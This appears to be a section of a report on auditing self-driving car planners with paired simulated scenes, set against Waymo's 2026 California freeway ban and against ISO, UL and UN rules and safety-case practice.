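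An average also applies only to the kind of driving that produced it. The edition of Waymo's safety page with data through December 2025 compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so those results don't cover freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that a Waymo car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

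Waymo then paused all its US freeway rides, which it had offered in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The pause is consistent with the crash figures, because a fleet can have a low crash rate on city streets and still handle freeway construction badly. Also, a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash.

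Video of a car trying to pass a patrol vehicle doesn't show why the car did so. The software may have missed the vehicle, or detected it and treated it as ordinary slow traffic. Paired scenes could help separate these explanations. The auditor could rebuild the incident in a simulator with two versions of the scene. In one, a patrol car weaves across the lanes with its lights flashing. In the other, an ordinary car makes the same movements. The planner should stay behind the patrol car. If it plans the same path in both scenes, the auditor can check whether the planner represents the flashing lights internally. Other pairs could differ only in whether cones close a lane.

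Paired scenes can also expose a fault before any car drives on public roads, or after a software update makes older crash figures less relevant. They are most useful for explaining a known incident or checking a specific concern. Only road records can show how often things go wrong overall.

### What standards and regulators require

As of late 2026, none of the main standards or rules for automated driving appears to require paired-scene tests by name, but the results can be used under several of them.

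ISO 21448 deals with danger that arises when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. One example is a planner that ignores a dark stationary car even though nothing in the planner has broken. Under the standard, a manufacturer looks for "triggering conditions" that lead to unsafe behaviour and assesses the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI in road vehicles more generally. UL 4600 requires a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, and leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

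*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these standards are hard to apply consistently to systems that learn from data. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that automotive safety standards don't yet cover VLA planners. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that even AI components with the lowest safety rating need an ISO 21448 analysis, because their limitations can still endanger people.

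The United Nations has gone further towards binding rules. In June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations approved two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties of manufacturers, including an audited safety management system, credible test environments and continued monitoring on the road. The car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

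Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

The UN texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a session report published with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* from GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles. An official assessor can still run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) allows the assessor to choose scenarios with the manufacturer's safety claims in mind and to test in simulation. If a manufacturer claims that its car stops for stationary vehicles in all lighting, an assessor could check this with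 pairs of scenes that differ only in the stationary vehicle's lights.

More specific rules may follow. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems, saying it is hard to see how they reach decisions and to find the cause of an accident. Paired scenes address part of both problems. That same month, the Netherlands proposed instead that authorities check how a company manages its AI and avoid AI test procedures for individual products. Drafts from the next phase of the UN work are due by January 2029.

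US federal rules focus on what happens after deployment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 31, 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, work zones and advanced testing methods among the possible chapters. Any of these could include paired tests, but the guidance would not require companies to run them.

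### Where the results fit in a safety case

A safety case argues from evidence to a claim and states the assumptions the argument depends on. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops templates for such arguments, using SimLingo as an example. An invented entry for a tail-light audit might look like this.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight on city streets, the planner stops for a stationary car in its lane whether or not the car's lights are on |
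| Evidence | No flips in 6,000 independent pairs, and closed-loop runs of 200 of them without a collision |
| Assumptions | The edited lamps look real to the planner, and the car meets a dark stationary car about once per 1,000 miles |
| Not covered | Night, heavy rain, freeways |
| Repeat the audit after | Any change to the planner, the cameras or the area of operation |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj show how their results would fit into ISO 21448. For each situation, they report the strongest image noise at which the average path error stays within 15% of normal. The planner may operate in noise up to this limit, and stronger noise counts as a triggering condition. The share of high-severity changes indicates how bad a failure is likely to be. A situation passes only if both figures are acceptable. They call the mapping exploratory and don't say how to derive an acceptable share from the level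 of risk society would tolerate.

A company can use the risk calculation to set such a limit. If it allows a single fault to cause at most one injury crash per billion miles, and takes the other two numbers from the invented example, the planner may decide wrongly in at most 0.05% of encounters. The safety case should show how the limit changes if the encounter rate is three times higher than assumed.

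A failing pair also belongs in the safety case, as evidence against its claim. The manufacturer can repair the planner or show that another system reliably prevents the crash. Until it does one of these, it can restrict where the car drives. If it relies on emergency braking, it needs to test the braking system in the scenes where the planner fails, since the system's general record may come mostly from easier scenes.

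The evidence applies only to the version the auditor tested, because retraining can change what a model relies on, as Jost and colleagues found. Under the Dutch proposal, manufacturers would not need a new approval after each model update, so whether anyone runs the pairs again would depend largely on the manufacturers' own change-control process.
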